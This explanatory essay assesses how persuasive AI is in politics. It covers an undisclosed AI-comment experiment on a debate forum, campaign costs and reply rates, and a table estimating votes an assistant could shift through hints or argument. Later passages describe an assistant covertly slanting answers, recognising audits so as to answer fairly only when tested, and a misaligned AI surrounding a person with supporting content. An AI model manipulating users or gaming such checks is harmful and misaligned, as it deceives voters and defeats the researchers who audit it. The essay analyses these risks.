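The people the AI tried to persuade had not agreed to take part and could not withdraw. Some had shared personal opinions with what they thought was a fellow victim or a professional. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators found out only when the researchers told them afterwards. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

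The experiment also overstates how many people an AI could reach. People go to r/ChangeMyView to read arguments against their own opinions, which makes them one of the easiest audiences on the internet to persuade. Posters expect replies, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. A persuader could use the same method on any forum where people ask strangers for advice, but it would be hard to reach most voters that way. The experiment also had no control group, and nobody checked whether the changes of opinion lasted.

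### Why there is so little to see

Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants have agreed to listen, tend to trust what they read, and may not hold their opinions very strongly. A canvasser, by contrast, first has to get people to listen.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Ben Tappin, who worked on the large British study of 19 models, emphasizes that people have to be willing to talk.

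The cost of persuading voters also suggests that reaching them is a serious obstacle. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. With $10 million, a campaign could therefore persuade 133,000 to 208,000 people instead of 100,000. That is a real advantage, but it is limited because the campaign still has to pay to reach people, even though the AI can talk to them for almost nothing.

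But a superpersuasive AI would presumably also reach more people, because getting a stranger to reply to a text is a kind of persuasion. If it raised the reply rate from 1.7% to 5%, it would roughly triple the number of votes gained, even if it were no more convincing in conversation. The reply rate probably has a ceiling, because many people never read texts from unknown numbers, and more may ignore them once every campaign has a chatbot.

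A different explanation is that campaigns have barely started using AI to persuade voters. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), AI agents that would telephone voters to persuade them were still "on the horizon" for Republicans in April 2026, and Democrats had been much slower to adopt AI. Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* compares AI with social media, whose potential in American politics became obvious only when Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign used it well, and no candidate has yet done the same with AI.

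Linch gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the laboratory results when judging how persuasive AI is today, but expects AI to become more persuasive in the real world. Linch also notes that published studies lag behind the newest models.

If campaigns have just been slow to adopt AI, its influence should grow quickly as they learn to use it, perhaps as soon as the 2028 presidential election. If the obstacle is getting people's attention, better models and more spending will help much less, and an AI would need another way to reach people. The similar reply rates in different campaigns favour the attention explanation for text messages. They don't settle the question for telephone calls, video or personal agents, which campaigns have hardly tried.

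### Assistants that people already consult

People come to assistants like ChatGPT with questions, so whoever controls a popular one starts with much of the reach that campaigns lack. *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the hundreds of millions of people who use such tools each week as a captive audience.

The only long experiment on this found very little persuasion. The eight weeks of hints about basic income that Velez and colleagues tested would have changed about 1% of votes in a referendum, which is within the margin of error. But a small effect on many people can still matter. Suppose 40% of voters use the same assistant, and suppose that another assistant openly argues for one side, but only when voters ask about the election, which 10% of them do:

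| Route | Voters reached | Changed per 100 reached | Share that lasts | Votes gained per million voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot sends texts | 1.7% | 10 | A third | 570 |
| Assistant drops hints until election day | 40% | 1 | All | 4,000 |
| Assistant argues when asked | 10% | 10 | A third | 3,300 |

The 40% and 10% figures are invented, and the true effect of hints could be zero. Candidates may also be harder to promote than a policy that most voters seldom think about. But the assistant could persuade the people it reaches at a tenth of the rate the campaign chatbot achieves in conversation and still gain about seven times as many votes.

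The total could also be quite predictable even if nobody could say which users would change their minds. If each of 400,000 users independently had a 1% chance of switching, the total would almost always be between 3,800 and 4,200. The real uncertainty would be much larger, because the persuader wouldn't know whether the average chance was 1%, 0.1% or zero. But it could find out before the election by trying different wording on random groups of users, provided it could tell how their opinions had changed.

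An AI that controlled more than the conversation might be even more persuasive. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such an AI could target a person's allies and social media as well as the person, so that almost everything the person saw would support its case. It also argues that rival AIs might not prevent this, since they might not be in a position to catch each other's lies. Evidence from today's campaigns can't test this argument about future systems, because no campaign has had nearly that much control.

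Almost anyone can send outside messages, but only a few companies run assistants with hundreds of millions of users. Those companies would risk losing users if people noticed a bias, as the basic income experiment suggests. Researchers can also ask an assistant the same political question thousands of times and publish any slant they find. This check works much less well if the assistant can recognise a test and answer fairly, or if it slants its answers only for a small group of voters whom the researchers don't know to imitate.
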